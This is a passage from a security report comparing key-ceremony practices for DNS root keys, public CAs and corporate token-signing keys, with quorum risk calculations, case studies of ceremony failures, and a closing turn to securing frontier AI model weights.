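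| Secure processor built into a server | A separate component of the server holds the key | Fewer protections, and less isolation from the rest of the server | Low and moderate |
| Confidential computing | The processor isolates and encrypts the memory in use | More ways in for an attacker | Low and moderate |

Several common defaults would fail this test. An agency with a moderate-rated system could not leave an AD FS key in software on an ordinary server, keep PingFederate's OpenID Connect keys in ordinary memory, or rely on Shibboleth's key file. It would need an HSM or one of the other two methods.

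Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft says that the key must be generated inside a module validated under FIPS 140 but, unlike the rules for public CAs, sets no minimum level. It does not require a script, a witness or an auditor's report for creating the key. Its nearest equivalent to a key ceremony is a recommendation that two or more people take part when staff distribute keys by hand, especially long-lived or valuable ones.

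Companies prefer automation, which avoids copying mistakes and makes frequent replacement practical. A CA creates a public root only once in decades, so it can gather a roomful of people to do it. A key that changes every month would need twelve such sessions a year, and custodians would soon stop reading the script.

The recommended limits on how long a key should be used depend on who its theft would harm. A cloud supplier should use a key shared by several customers for no more than 30 days, and a key reserved for one customer for no more than three months. An organisation that runs its own identity provider may use a key for up to a year. Microsoft's 2016 key, which served a vast number of personal accounts, would have exceeded the shared limit about 85 times over. SAML certificates usually last three, five or ten years, which is also far beyond these limits if the supplier uses the same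 key throughout.

To change keys without interrupting logins, the identity provider publishes the new public key before it starts signing with it, so that relying parties accept both keys for a while. When the overlap ends, it removes the old public key from the published list. The organisation must then destroy every copy of the old private key, including backups. It can also watch for tokens that refer to a retired key, since these may come from a misconfigured system or from someone trying to use a stolen key.

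Galluzzo and Regenscheid also want each key to work in as small an area as reasonable, such as one customer or one group of customers. A service must reject a token signed with a key from outside its area, even if the signature is mathematically valid. This check, which failed in 2023, limits the damage from a stolen key, whatever hardware held it.

The draft advises against symmetric signing keys, where the identity provider and the relying party share one secret. The relying party must then guard the secret as well, and could use it to forge tokens. The draft acknowledges, however, that if every pair of systems has its own secret, stealing one exposes only the logins between those two systems.

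The advice on backups is similar to the rules for public CAs. The organisation must protect a backup as well as the working key, and should encrypt it with another key held in tamper-evident hardware. It must also record which people and systems may receive a copy, including copies at other sites, and review that record regularly. A company that follows this advice would have some of the evidence that Microsoft lacked in 2023.

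*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025) deals with the wider exchange between identity providers and relying parties. This volume, SP 800-63C-4, became final on 31 July 2025. It sets three levels of assurance for passing a login from one organisation to another, and mainly covers how the two sides agree to trust each other and what a token must prove.

At the highest level, the employee must also show the relying party that they hold a key or device of their own. If the relying party registered that key or device earlier, someone with a stolen signing key can't get in with a forged token alone. But if the token itself identifies the key or device, the forger can name one of their own.

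### Private hierarchies that pay for an audit

Some organisations have their private CAs audited although no browser maker requires it. Microsoft has obtained WebTrust reports on CAs that serve only its internal systems, and Entrust has obtained them for private hierarchies. The general WebTrust criteria do not require a CA to be publicly trusted. Auditors use them to assess a CA against its own published practices and a standard set of controls, and separate criteria cover the rules for website certificates.

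A report under the general criteria covers the CAs and locations it names, over a stated period. The auditor examines how the CA generates, stores, backs up, uses and destroys its keys, how it issues and revokes certificates, and how it protects its buildings and computers. As in the reports on key ceremonies, the auditor gives an opinion on a declaration by the CA's management. A reader should check the list of CAs first, because a company may have one hierarchy audited and leave another out.

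A company would probably pay for an outside audit to reassure its customers. When a bank buys private certificates from Entrust, no browser maker polices the supplier, and Entrust can use one audit to answer questions that hundreds of customers would otherwise ask separately. A company's own internal CA may have no such customers, so the main benefit is that an outsider looks for mistakes the staff have stopped noticing.

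These audits do not normally cover token-signing keys, because their criteria apply to systems that issue certificates. Cloud identity providers usually buy broader security audits, such as SOC 2, which cover key management among many other subjects. A clean SOC 2 report does not establish that anyone witnessed the signing key being generated, or that the key has always been in an HSM.

### Public and corporate keys compared

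The last column of the table describes common product defaults. Companies that follow the advice from Microsoft or NIST will do better than these defaults, and a large cloud supplier may already have its keys in HSMs.

| | Public root key | Public issuing CA's key | Typical token-signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Several people follow a script; an auditor attends or reviews the video, and reports | Several people in a secured place; script and auditor only recommended if the CA belongs to the root's owner | Software creates it, often with nobody watching |
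| Storage | HSM at FIPS 140 Level 3 or equivalent, with no network connection | HSM to the same standard, online | Server memory, a file or a database; HSM optional |
| Activation | For scheduled tasks; the CA's own rules set the quorum | Normally stays active | Automatic when the server starts, then stays active |
| Logging | Every event in the key's life, kept for at least two years after the key or its last certificate ends | Same as for a root | Depends on the product and the administrator's settings |
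| Rotation | Chrome and Mozilla stop trusting a root for websites about 15 years after its key was made | Every few years, as the CA decides | From a few months to 20 years |
| Outside checks | Yearly published audit; browser makers can remove the root | Yearly published audit; the root's owner can revoke the CA | None required for the key itself |

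## Can an offline root govern a key that signs all day?

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 staff who each use 20 tokens a day, and 50,000 workloads (running copies of programs) that each renew a token every hour. The staff need 100,000 signatures a day and the workloads need 1.2 million, for an average of about 15 signatures a second.

No quorum of custodians could approve each signature. Reducing staff logins would hardly help, because programs account for 92% of the signatures.

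Because it signs all day, the token-signing key corresponds to the key of an online issuing CA, not a root. The lab could still copy the layer above, where an offline key signs, a few times a year, a statement listing the online keys and their validity dates. A relying party stores the offline key's public half, called a trust anchor, uses it to check the statement, and then checks tokens with the online keys listed there.

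### How the DNS root does it

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and every other ending. The root zone has been digitally signed under the DNSSEC specifications since 2010, and two organisations hold the keys. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, holds the zone signing key (ZSK) and uses it to sign the list whenever it changes. PTI, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, holds the key signing key (KSK), which signs only the set of public keys currently in use.

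The KSK comes out of its safe about four times a year, according to *Key Signing Ceremonies* by IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root zone. Verisign's Duane Wessels describes the exchange between ICANN and Verisign in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a key signing request, a file of public keys for the next calendar quarter. The request divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and lists the keys for each. At the ceremony, staff start a laptop from a DVD, connect it to the HSM and load the request from a USB stick.

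The laptop calculates the request's SHA-256 hash and displays it as 32 words. A Verisign employee, who has proved their identity and employment, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and the others compare them with the screen. The words, which in one published example begin "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur", alternate between two and three syllables, so a listener is likely to notice if one is missing. If the lists match, the administrator lets the program continue and the HSM signs all nine key sets.

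IANA returns the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day. Verisign checks them and publishes each one when its slot begins. The relying party is a resolver, a server that looks up names for users. It fetches the current key set, checks the KSK's signature and the dates, and then uses the ZSK in the set to check the entry it is looking up.

Each signature lasts 21 days, but a new slot starts every ten. In the last quarter of 2022, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October and the second from 11 October to 1 November. Verisign could therefore have published the second set up to 11 days late without breaking anything.

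Signing ahead also gives the ceremony some slack. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* records a session in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026 that signed the keys for the first quarter of 2027, 50 days before they were needed. IANA had reserved the following day as a backup.

### Who has to be there

PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven trusted people from four roles to reach and use the key:

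| Task | People required |
|---|---|
| Enter the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| Reach the HSMs and smartcards | One from each of two pairs of safe controllers |
| Activate an HSM | Three of seven crypto officers |
| Rebuild the key that protects the backups | Five of seven holders of recovery shares |

The crypto officers are volunteers from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Each has a physical key to a deposit box containing a smartcard, and the cards stay in the secure facility. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes. The PIN therefore adds no protection, and security depends on the boxes, the building and the other people present. Three officers must stay for as long as the HSM is active, so the quorum applies to using the HSM as well as activating it.

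PTI chose these numbers to keep the chance of a group being able to collude below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The binomial formula gives a chance of about one in 266 that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest. Also requiring a dishonest person in each pair of safe controllers reduces this to about one in 28,000. Requiring a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness too reduces it to about one in 1.4 million with three people in each role, but only to about one in 810,000 with four, because a larger pool contains more people who might be dishonest. The formula also assumes that people turn dishonest independently, which would not hold if someone set out to bribe or threaten all of them.

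PTI also forbids anyone with a role in controlling the KSK from helping to control the ZSK, so no single insider can both create an online key and help vouch for it. A company could do the equivalent by keeping its identity provider's administrators out of the quorum for the offline key.

### When a DNS key is stolen, lost or replaced

The 2022 request used the same ZSK in all nine key sets, the last of which ran until 10 January 2023. A thief who copied that key in early October, along with the signed sets that Verisign was storing for later, could in theory have used it for more than three months if they could also intercept a victim's DNS traffic. Replacing the key would not have stopped this, because a resolver accepts any key set with a valid signature and current dates.

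PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers a stolen ZSK in only one sentence, which commits PTI to supporting an emergency replacement under Verisign's direction. PTI aims to restore its essential operations, including signing, within 48 hours of an incident. A scheduled ceremony can take place at 30 days' notice. If PTI loses the KSK altogether, it expects to find out no later than the next ceremony, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures left.

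Replacing the KSK is slower because every resolver has to learn the new public key. PTI publishes the new key in a set signed with the old key, and most resolvers adopt it automatically after seeing it there for 30 days. The wait gives PTI time to notice and revoke the old key if someone steals it and uses it to introduce a key of their own.

In the latest change, the new key, KSK-2024, appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025 and was due to take over on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. It did so, and four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, although some systems were affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, JPRS.

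The reported failures involved machines that knew only the old key. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose mail servers, running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, could not look up signed domains and left messages undelivered. It also mentions an ASUS router with the same problem.

The old key remains a trust anchor until PTI revokes it, scheduled for 11 January 2027. The old key has to sign its own revocation and is due to leave the root zone on 22 March. The switch, revocation and removal each fall on the first day of a ten-day slot, so under the normal schedule custodians sign for them weeks ahead and no one has to open a safe on the day.

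IANA wants to change the KSK every three years, but the 2024-2026 rollover was only the second change since 2010. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) that the first was delayed a year, to 2018, because data from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. The pandemic and a change of HSM supplier delayed the second.

The next key change will also replace the signature method. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) favours signing with both the old and new methods for a time, and shortening Verisign's key so that the extra signatures do not make replies too large. Domain Brief reports that PTI should generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and that the RSA key should retire in 2029.

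### Signed files, federations and driving licences

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for protecting software updates. A program using it is installed with a root file, which lists the public keys for each job in the system and how many of them must sign. Suppose the installed root file is version 7. The program downloads version 8 from the update server and accepts it only if enough of the keys in version 7 and enough of those in version 8 have signed it. It repeats this until there is no newer version, then checks that the last one has not expired.

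An online key listed in the root file signs a short-lived statement about which files are current, so the server can confirm many times a day that nothing has changed. If someone steals that key, the root keyholders sign a new root file that omits it. Programs drop the key when they next update, so nobody has to visit each computer.

Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF to distribute the public keys of its own online systems. Five people hold its root keys on separate hardware tokens, and three of them must sign a new root file. Each adds an ordinary signature to the same file, and the relying party counts the signatures, whereas ICANN's officers unlock one shared key. Sigstore's keyholders can sign from different cities on different days, which makes an emergency session much easier to arrange, but nobody sees the state of the computer each of them uses.

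Sigstore's CA gives a developer a ten-minute certificate after the developer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The CA fetches those providers' public keys from web addresses, so Sigstore's root protects Sigstore's own keys but not the providers'. A thief with a provider's token-signing key could still obtain a certificate in a developer's name.

OpenID Federation, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, applies the idea to logins. Each identity provider publishes a signed file about itself, with its public keys and the name of the body that vouches for it. A relying party fetches this file, then asks that body for a signed statement about the provider. It continues upward until it reaches a trust anchor whose public key it already has. The chain is valid only until the earliest expiry date in it.

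The specification gives each provider a key for signing these files and separate keys for signing tokens. The provider can put its token keys in the signed file, publish them in another signed file, or give only a web address where relying parties can fetch them. If it gives only the address, the chain authenticates the address but not the keys there, so an intruder who controls that page can add a key. The trust anchor's key may also be online, since the anchor has to answer requests for statements. The key can stay offline if the operator signs the statements in advance, as PTI does.

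Mobile driving licences, which follow the ISO/IEC 18013-5 standard, use a two-layer chain much like that of a public CA. The licensing authority's root certifies document signer keys for up to 457 days. When the authority issues a licence to a phone, a document signer key signs the licence data and the phone's public key. At an airport or bar, the phone sends the signed data and the document signer's certificate, and signs fresh data to prove that nobody has copied the licence. The reader already holds the authority's root and uses it to check the certificate, so it can work without a network connection.

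This arrangement reduces the load on the authority's online key. That key signs when a licence is issued or renewed, and the phone signs each time its owner shows the licence. A company could move some of its signing load in the same way by giving staff devices and workloads certificates for their own keys.

SPIFFE, a standard for workload identities, allows an offline root to govern a key that signs all day. In SPIRE, its main implementation, a server confirms what each workload is and issues it a certificate that lasts an hour by default. The workload presents this certificate to other services and proves that it has the matching private key. An offline root could serve as the upstream CA that issues the server's own CA certificate.

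By default, however, SPIRE's CA certificate lasts only 24 hours, and the server requests a new one before it expires, so a CA that signs directly for SPIRE has to be online. The usual solution is to put an online CA between the offline root and SPIRE. The root certifies this CA for some months, the CA certifies the SPIRE server every day, and the server certifies workloads every hour.

SPIRE can also issue workloads signed tokens instead of certificates. It signs those with a separate key that does not chain to the upstream CA, so the offline root has no control over the tokens issued to any of the lab's 50,000 workloads.

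### One ceremony, thirteen weeks

The invented lab could adapt ICANN's schedule. Before each quarter, its identity provider generates 13 key pairs in an HSM, one for each week, and exports the public keys to a file. At the ceremony, the custodians check the file's hash against the one the identity team reads out, then activate the offline key and sign 13 key sets with it. Each set has a version number, a start date and an end date. The lab publishes one set every Monday.

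Each set should last longer than a week so that a single missed publication doesn't stop every login. A nine-day set gives the lab two days to fix a fault, and tokens signed just before the change stay valid. But a thief who steals a key on the first day of its set can use it for all nine days.

Suppose an intruder copies keys at noon on Wednesday of week 5, and the lab notices at once:

| What happens | How long the thief can forge tokens |
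|---|---|
| Thief has only the week 5 key | 6½ days |
| Thief has the keys for every remaining week | 62½ days |
| Thief has a single key that the lab uses all quarter | 62½ days |
| The lab holds an emergency ceremony within 48 hours, and relying parties check daily for new sets | About 3 days |

The second row would apply if the intruder could copy all the keys on the token server. The lab has to generate the 13 pairs in advance, because the custodians can sign only public keys that already exist. Keeping each later key in an HSM that stays locked until that key's week would help, as long as the locked HSM does not accept commands from the same administrators.

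In the first row, the lab cannot move to the next key early, because the set for week 6 is not valid until Monday. It also cannot withdraw the set it has published, because the thief's copy passes the same checks as the original. Only the offline key can sign a replacement with a higher version number, so the lab must gather its custodians, stop all logins, or wait for the set to expire.

The three-day figure also assumes that relying parties remember the highest version they have seen and refuse anything older. If the thief controls a relying party's connection, that party may never receive the new set and would keep accepting the old key until the end date. Applications should also end sessions that began during the theft, because many trust a login for hours or days without checking another token.

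The lab could react faster if the custodians signed a spare set for each week, naming a key in a sealed HSM, and left the sets in the safe. PTI's policy similarly allows it to make extra signatures for disasters and withhold them until they are close enough to their dates. The lab would still need people to open the safe, but they would not need to activate the offline key. The spare sets must stay out of the identity provider's reach, since an intruder might otherwise copy them.

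The lab could also require a key to appear both in the signed set and on an ordinary web page that administrators can edit before anyone accepts it. Administrators could then withdraw a key within hours by removing it from the page, but adding a key would still take a ceremony. An intruder who controlled the page could restore a stolen key but could not introduce a new one.

Shorter periods would help too. Daily sets would require 91 signatures per ceremony, which an HSM can make in seconds. But if each set lasted only two days, a publishing fault would have to be fixed within a day. ICANN accepts 21-day signatures partly because a failure at the root could affect resolvers everywhere, and a company can reasonably choose a smaller margin.

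### Who checks the offline key?

The offline key protects only relying parties that check its signature, and most business applications do not. They rely on the keys at the identity provider's web address or on a certificate that someone installed by hand, so even a flawless key ceremony would not change how they log people in.

A token can carry a chain of certificates in its header, but ordinary login software ignores the chain and looks up the key by its label in the fetched list. The lab could change software it writes itself, but not the code of an outside payroll service.

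| Relying party | What it checks | Does an offline root help? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical OpenID Connect application | Keys fetched from a web address | No |
| Typical SAML application | One stored certificate | No |
| Shibboleth, set to require signed metadata | Signature and expiry date on the file of keys | Yes |
| Software that supports OpenID Federation, such as Connect2id or Authlete | A chain of statements up to a trust anchor | Yes, if the chain covers the token keys |
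| Services that use SPIFFE certificates, often through the Envoy proxy | The certificate chain | Yes, but not for SPIFFE tokens |
| Amazon's IAM Roles Anywhere | A workload's certificate chain up to a CA that the customer registers | Yes |
| Sigstore's tools | Keys distributed through TUF | Yes, for signatures on software |

Shibboleth comes closest to the lab's design. Universities already exchange metadata files that list each identity provider's addresses and certificates and are signed by a federation operator. Shibboleth can refuse a file that lacks a valid signature or an end date, so a company could sign such files 13 at a time. IAM Roles Anywhere matters because it gives access to a large cloud supplier. It exchanges a workload's certificate for temporary Amazon credentials, and the customer can register an offline root as the trusted CA.

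Workloads are therefore the best place for the lab to start. They account for 92% of its signatures, and the lab often controls the software at both ends. Staff logins to outside services are the hardest to convert, because each supplier would have to change its product.

A company could put a gateway in front of older applications to check the signed key sets and pass on a login that the applications understand. This brings more of them under the ceremony, but the gateway becomes another identity root, because an intruder who controls it could send an application any user name without the offline key.

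One advantage of the present arrangement is that applications that fetch keys stop accepting a stolen key once the provider removes it from its list and their stored copy refreshes, typically within a day. A relying party that trusted only a nine-day signed set could take longer. The offline root makes keys harder to add, but also harder to remove without the extra web page or an emergency ceremony.

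The offline root also does not protect against an administrator who misuses the identity provider without changing its keys, for example by resetting an executive's passkey and logging in as that person. The identity provider would sign the resulting token with a genuine key from the current set.

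## How do key ceremonies fail, and what do they cost?

A company that counts on holding an emergency ceremony within 48 hours assumes that enough custodians can reach the room, that they still have their cards or keys, and that the safe will open. Each assumption has failed at least once since 2020. In the best-documented cases, the safeguards locked out the people entitled to use the key, and no thief was involved.

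### A lost share

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main learned society for cryptographers, elects its leaders online. IACR (2025) announced an election for three directors and four officers, with voting from 13 October to 14 November. The election used Helios, a voting system that encrypts every ballot and keeps the total unreadable until people called trustees decrypt it.

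The three members of the election committee were the trustees, and each held a private key. All three had to take part. According to the association's statement, reposted by Gutmann (2025) in *When your security is too secure*, this rule stopped any two trustees from fixing the result or reading individual votes.

According to DIGIT, two trustees supplied their shares of the decryption after voting closed. The third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his private key. The encrypted votes were intact, but nobody could count them. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

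The IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, so voting closed 36 days later than planned. NDTV reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that two of the three keys would be enough in future. Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him, although the presidency was one of the seven posts up for election. The security writer Bruce Schneier covered the change to two keys in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and some of his readers asked whether it made collusion too easy.

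The association had some warning, because seventeen months earlier IACR (2024) had carried the abstract of a paper arguing that trustees are harder to use than they seem, partly because they rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. Asking each trustee to decrypt a dummy ballot would have been an easy test. It could not have recovered a lost key, but it might have revealed the loss before voting opened.

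Hardware failure can also destroy a key. In July 2009 news came out that Germany's electronic health card scheme had lost the root key for its test systems, because an HSM had erased itself and nobody had a backup. If an HSM is designed to erase its secrets under attack, a fault can also trigger the erasure. Patients' cards did not depend on the test root, but an operator that lost a production root this way could not use it to certify another issuing CA or sign another revocation list.

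### A safe that would not open

ICANN planned its 40th key signing ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance could not open one of the two safes. According to an account reproduced in Schneier (2020), *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, the locking mechanism would not retract. Some participants had already flown in, and ICANN had to give up the backup date as well.

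Kim Davies, the head of IANA, first considered moving the ceremony to the duplicate site in Virginia (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). But each site has its own volunteer crypto officers, so a move would have meant calling in a different group. ICANN decided to repair the safe instead.

Work began on the Friday morning. The locksmith, pictured in The Register (2020), spent two full working days on the floor drilling out the lock. On Saturday afternoon, California time, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at about midnight UTC, a little over three days late.

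The delay did no damage. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the fault posed no threat to the material in the safe, and ICANN already had signatures for the rest of the quarter. The same delay could have left a company without valid signatures if it signed its key sets on the last possible day.

Checking the lock two weeks before the ceremony would have left time for the drilling. It would also have required an extra visit to the safe, which the witnesses would have had to attend and record. A company has to weigh that extra work against the disruption of finding a fault late.

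### When nobody could travel

Ten weeks later, the COVID-19 pandemic prevented the crypto officers from travelling to ICANN's next ceremony, planned for 23 April 2020 in Virginia. Domain Incite (2020) explains that without a ceremony, checks on DNS signatures would have begun to fail in July, and anyone whose network made those checks might have been unable to look up domain names.

In the least desirable option, which InfoQ (2020) described as the most likely at the time, staff who lived in California would enter the building, possibly with a locksmith, and force open the deposit boxes that held the smartcards. ICANN instead had four volunteers send in the keys to their boxes, and staff acted on their behalf in El Segundo with as few people in the room as possible, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

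ICANN also planned to sign key sets for nine months instead of three, which would cover the root until the end of March 2021. This spared everyone two more trips during the pandemic, but it left 27 signed key sets waiting for publication instead of nine, and ICANN cannot recall a signed set. An intruder who copied the stored sets and the matching online keys that summer could have misused them for longer than in a normal year.

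### Faults that nobody in the room can see

Public CAs have also held ceremonies that ran smoothly but produced faulty certificates, as Let's Encrypt and eMudhra did in 2025. A CA can revoke a faulty certificate and sign another with the same root. A missing witness is harder to put right, because nobody can go back and watch the key being made. If there is no complete video either, the CA will generally have to generate a new root key and start again.

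No one at a key ceremony can see faults inside the hardware. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon had been producing weak RSA keys in smartcards, YubiKeys (small USB security keys) and the security chips in many computers. An RSA key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody can guess. To find primes quickly, the library used a formula that could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and an attacker who knew the formula could calculate the private key from the public key.

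A team that generated a root on such a device would have followed every step correctly, with matching serial numbers, firmware version and hashes, and the key would still have been weak. A simple program can now identify these keys from the public half alone, so that test is worth adding to a ceremony script, although it would not catch a new flaw of this kind.

A second flaw in Infineon's software, called EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024 and affected ECDSA signatures. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, *t*, which the device should forget afterwards. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the signed document and *d* is the private key, then:

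s = (h + r × d) ÷ t

Anyone who learns *t* can rearrange this to find the private key:

d = (s × t − h) ÷ r

Both calculations use remainders after division by a known prime, as in Shamir's method. Infineon's code took slightly longer for some values of *t* than for others. Someone with the card and the right equipment could measure the difference from the card's electromagnetic emissions and work out *t*.

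The consequences for German doctors and pharmacists lasted well over a year. heise online's *Digital Health* reports that Gematik, the national agency for digital health, withdrew its approval of the affected professional identity cards in January 2025, and that the exchange was still going on in 2026. heise online's *Exchange campaign is a sign of non-functioning technology* (2026) cites the Hessian Medical Association's estimate of about 50,000 cards. One supplier, SHC+Care, argued that stopping all new cards at once would have endangered medical practices, because there were only four certified suppliers and the flaw affected several of them.

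A quorum can have the same weakness. If five keyholders each sign with their own token of the same model, a single flaw in that model may expose all five keys.

### Choosing a quorum

The number of custodians and the number who must act together determine how easily the owner can be locked out and how easily insiders can steal the key. Suppose that on any given day each custodian has a 10% chance of being unavailable and a 2% chance of being corrupt, and that these chances are independent.

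With five custodians and a quorum of three, the owner is locked out when at least three are missing. If each custodian has a 10% chance of being missing, the chance that exactly three are missing is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%, because there are ten ways to choose the three. Adding the chances that four or all five are missing brings the total to 0.86%. The same calculation with 2% instead of 10% gives the chance that three or more are corrupt.

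| Quorum | Too few custodians available | Enough corrupt custodians to use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0008% (1 in 125,000) |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.118% (1 in 845) |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.0078% (1 in 12,900) |
| 3 of 7 | 0.018% | 0.026% (1 in 3,800) |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.0005% (1 in 187,000) |

On these figures, the IACR's move from three of three to two of three makes a lockout about ten times less likely but collusion about 150 times more likely, so Schneier's readers were right that it weakens the protection. Three of five would have been better than two of three on both risks, and four of seven is better than three of three on both. These larger groups require more people to recruit, train and replace when they leave.

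The percentages are guesses, so the table is better for comparing designs than for prediction. With PTI's assumption of 5% instead of 2%, the estimated chance of collusion in a three-of-seven design rises from one in 3,800 to one in 266.

If a custodian has flu, the team can meet the following week, but losing a share permanently reduces the number left in that set. Further losses may go unnoticed until too few remain. The owner should therefore issue a new set of cards as soon as one goes missing, while the others can still meet the quorum.

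The risk of theft also grows over time. Suppose each custodian has a 2% chance per year of being corrupted, and whoever corrupts them keeps a usable copy of their share. Over a root's twenty years, each custodian has about a 33% chance of being corrupted, and the chance that at least three of five shares have leaked is about 21%. If the company appointed new custodians and issued new cards every year, the twenty-year chance would be only about 0.16%. This works only if the old cards no longer open anything, so the team must also destroy any backup that the old restore cards could decrypt.

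### Custodians who fail together

These calculations assume that one custodian's absence or dishonesty doesn't affect another's. Adding a 1% chance of an event that stops everyone at once, such as a fire in the only building or a company-wide travel ban, would raise the chance of a lockout from 0.018% to 1.02% when three of seven custodians are needed. Recruiting more custodians from the same building would not help. ICANN's volunteers live far apart, which protects them against a local disaster but kept them all away in 2020.

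The collusion figures are likewise too low if the custodians share management. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single executive can order or frighten all the custodians into acting, the risk is at least 0.1% whatever the quorum. For a four-of-seven quorum, that is almost 190 times the figure in the table.

Spreading custodians across departments and sites reduces both risks. If the quorum is three of five custodians, no department should have more than two, or its manager could assemble a quorum. No building should house more than two, because losing three would lock the owner out. A company therefore needs custodians from at least three departments and three sites. All employees still answer to the same chief executive, which is one reason ICANN uses outside volunteers.

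A briber or blackmailer looks for custodians with debts, grievances or relatives in another country, and a larger group gives them more people to choose from. But each person they approach might report them. Keeping the custodians' names secret makes the search harder, although colleagues can often work out who goes into the locked ceremony room.

### What the work costs

CAs and their auditors rarely publish what a ceremony costs, so most of the budget has to be estimated. Small USB HSMs like those CCAT uses typically cost hundreds of dollars, while the rack-mounted models that large CAs buy can cost tens of thousands. A company needs at least two devices, because the backup is of little use without a compatible HSM to load it into. The room may cost almost nothing if the company already has a lockable one with a safe, but building a vault may cost a great deal.

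Staff time is easier to estimate. If a company's first ceremony takes six people two days, and one of them spends another ten days writing and rehearsing the script, it would use 22 working days. Four half-day signing sessions a year with the same six people would take another 12 days annually. At $1,000 per day of staff time, the first ceremony would cost $22,000 and the signing sessions $12,000 a year, before travel and any audit fee. ICANN needs at least seven people at each of its four annual sessions, although its crypto officers are volunteers.

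Delay in an emergency can cost more than any of this. The cases with known dates show how long recovery can take and why:

| Event | Delay | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed safe at ICANN, 2020 | Just over 3 days | Drilling out the lock |
| Lost IACR trustee key, 2025 | 36 days | Holding the vote again |
| First change of the DNS root key | 1 year later than planned | Finding out whether resolvers were ready |
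| German professional cards with flawed chips | More than a year after the flaw became public | Replacing the cards |

The third case was a planned change of the DNS root key, which ICANN postponed from October 2017 to October 2018. According to BTW Media, ICANN used the extra year for more analysis, public comment and outreach to network operators before its board approved a new date. ICANN has never had to replace the key in an emergency, so nobody knows how long that would take. The signing would take minutes, but resolvers would also have to learn the new key, and a larger quorum or a better safe would not speed that up.

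A company can measure how long a key change takes by replacing one on a quiet weekend and recording when each application accepts the new key. A thief could keep using a stolen key until the slowest application has switched, unless the company cuts that application off.

### Are key ceremonies theatre?

Critics can argue that a ceremony protects a key only on the day it is created. The intruders at DigiNotar and in the SolarWinds campaign misused keys that were in daily use, so witnessing the creation of those keys would not have stopped them. A company might also feel safe after filming a ceremony and neglect the server that sends signing requests to the HSM.

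This criticism is largely correct for a key that signs all day, but an offline root signs only during ceremonies. The people who watched its creation, or their successors, also watch every later use, and an intruder has no server to take over between sessions. No theft of a properly offline public root is known, although the missing network connection may be a bigger reason for this than the witnesses.

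A company can show that a key has no hidden copies only when it creates the key. No later control can make up for missing evidence, as Microsoft found after the 2023 theft. The evidence is also useful for online keys, but it matters less if the company replaces them every month, because a copy taken at creation soon stops working.

The pandemic ceremony gives the critics a better argument. If ICANN's staff could stand in for the outsiders, the outsiders' presence may never have been essential. The fallback plan with the locksmith supports this argument more directly. Every smartcard's PIN is public, so a group of staff who could enter the building, open the safes and break into three boxes could have activated the HSM without any volunteer's consent.

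The boxes make it hard for staff to misuse the key secretly, because a forced box shows damage and a volunteer who finds it at the next session will ask why. In 2020 the volunteers had to hand over their keys, ICANN's board approved the plan, and ICANN announced it in advance. An insider forging a signature would have had to avoid all of that. The volunteers make misuse easier to discover but cannot physically prevent it, so they deter only insiders who expect somebody to check the boxes.

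Witnesses can see the screen and the serial numbers but not the HSM's computations, and they get tired. A longer script solves neither problem. With only four short sessions a year, people can stay attentive and still discover a forgotten PIN or a jammed lock before an emergency.

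## Which practices should a frontier AI lab adopt?

A frontier AI lab should plan for a patient, well-funded thief who may have help from an insider. The most serious threat is a state-backed group that wants the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without the lab's restrictions. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level for each, from SL1, which defends against amateurs, to SL5, which defends against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, along with criminal syndicates.

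*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top class of attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted security staff at several labs.

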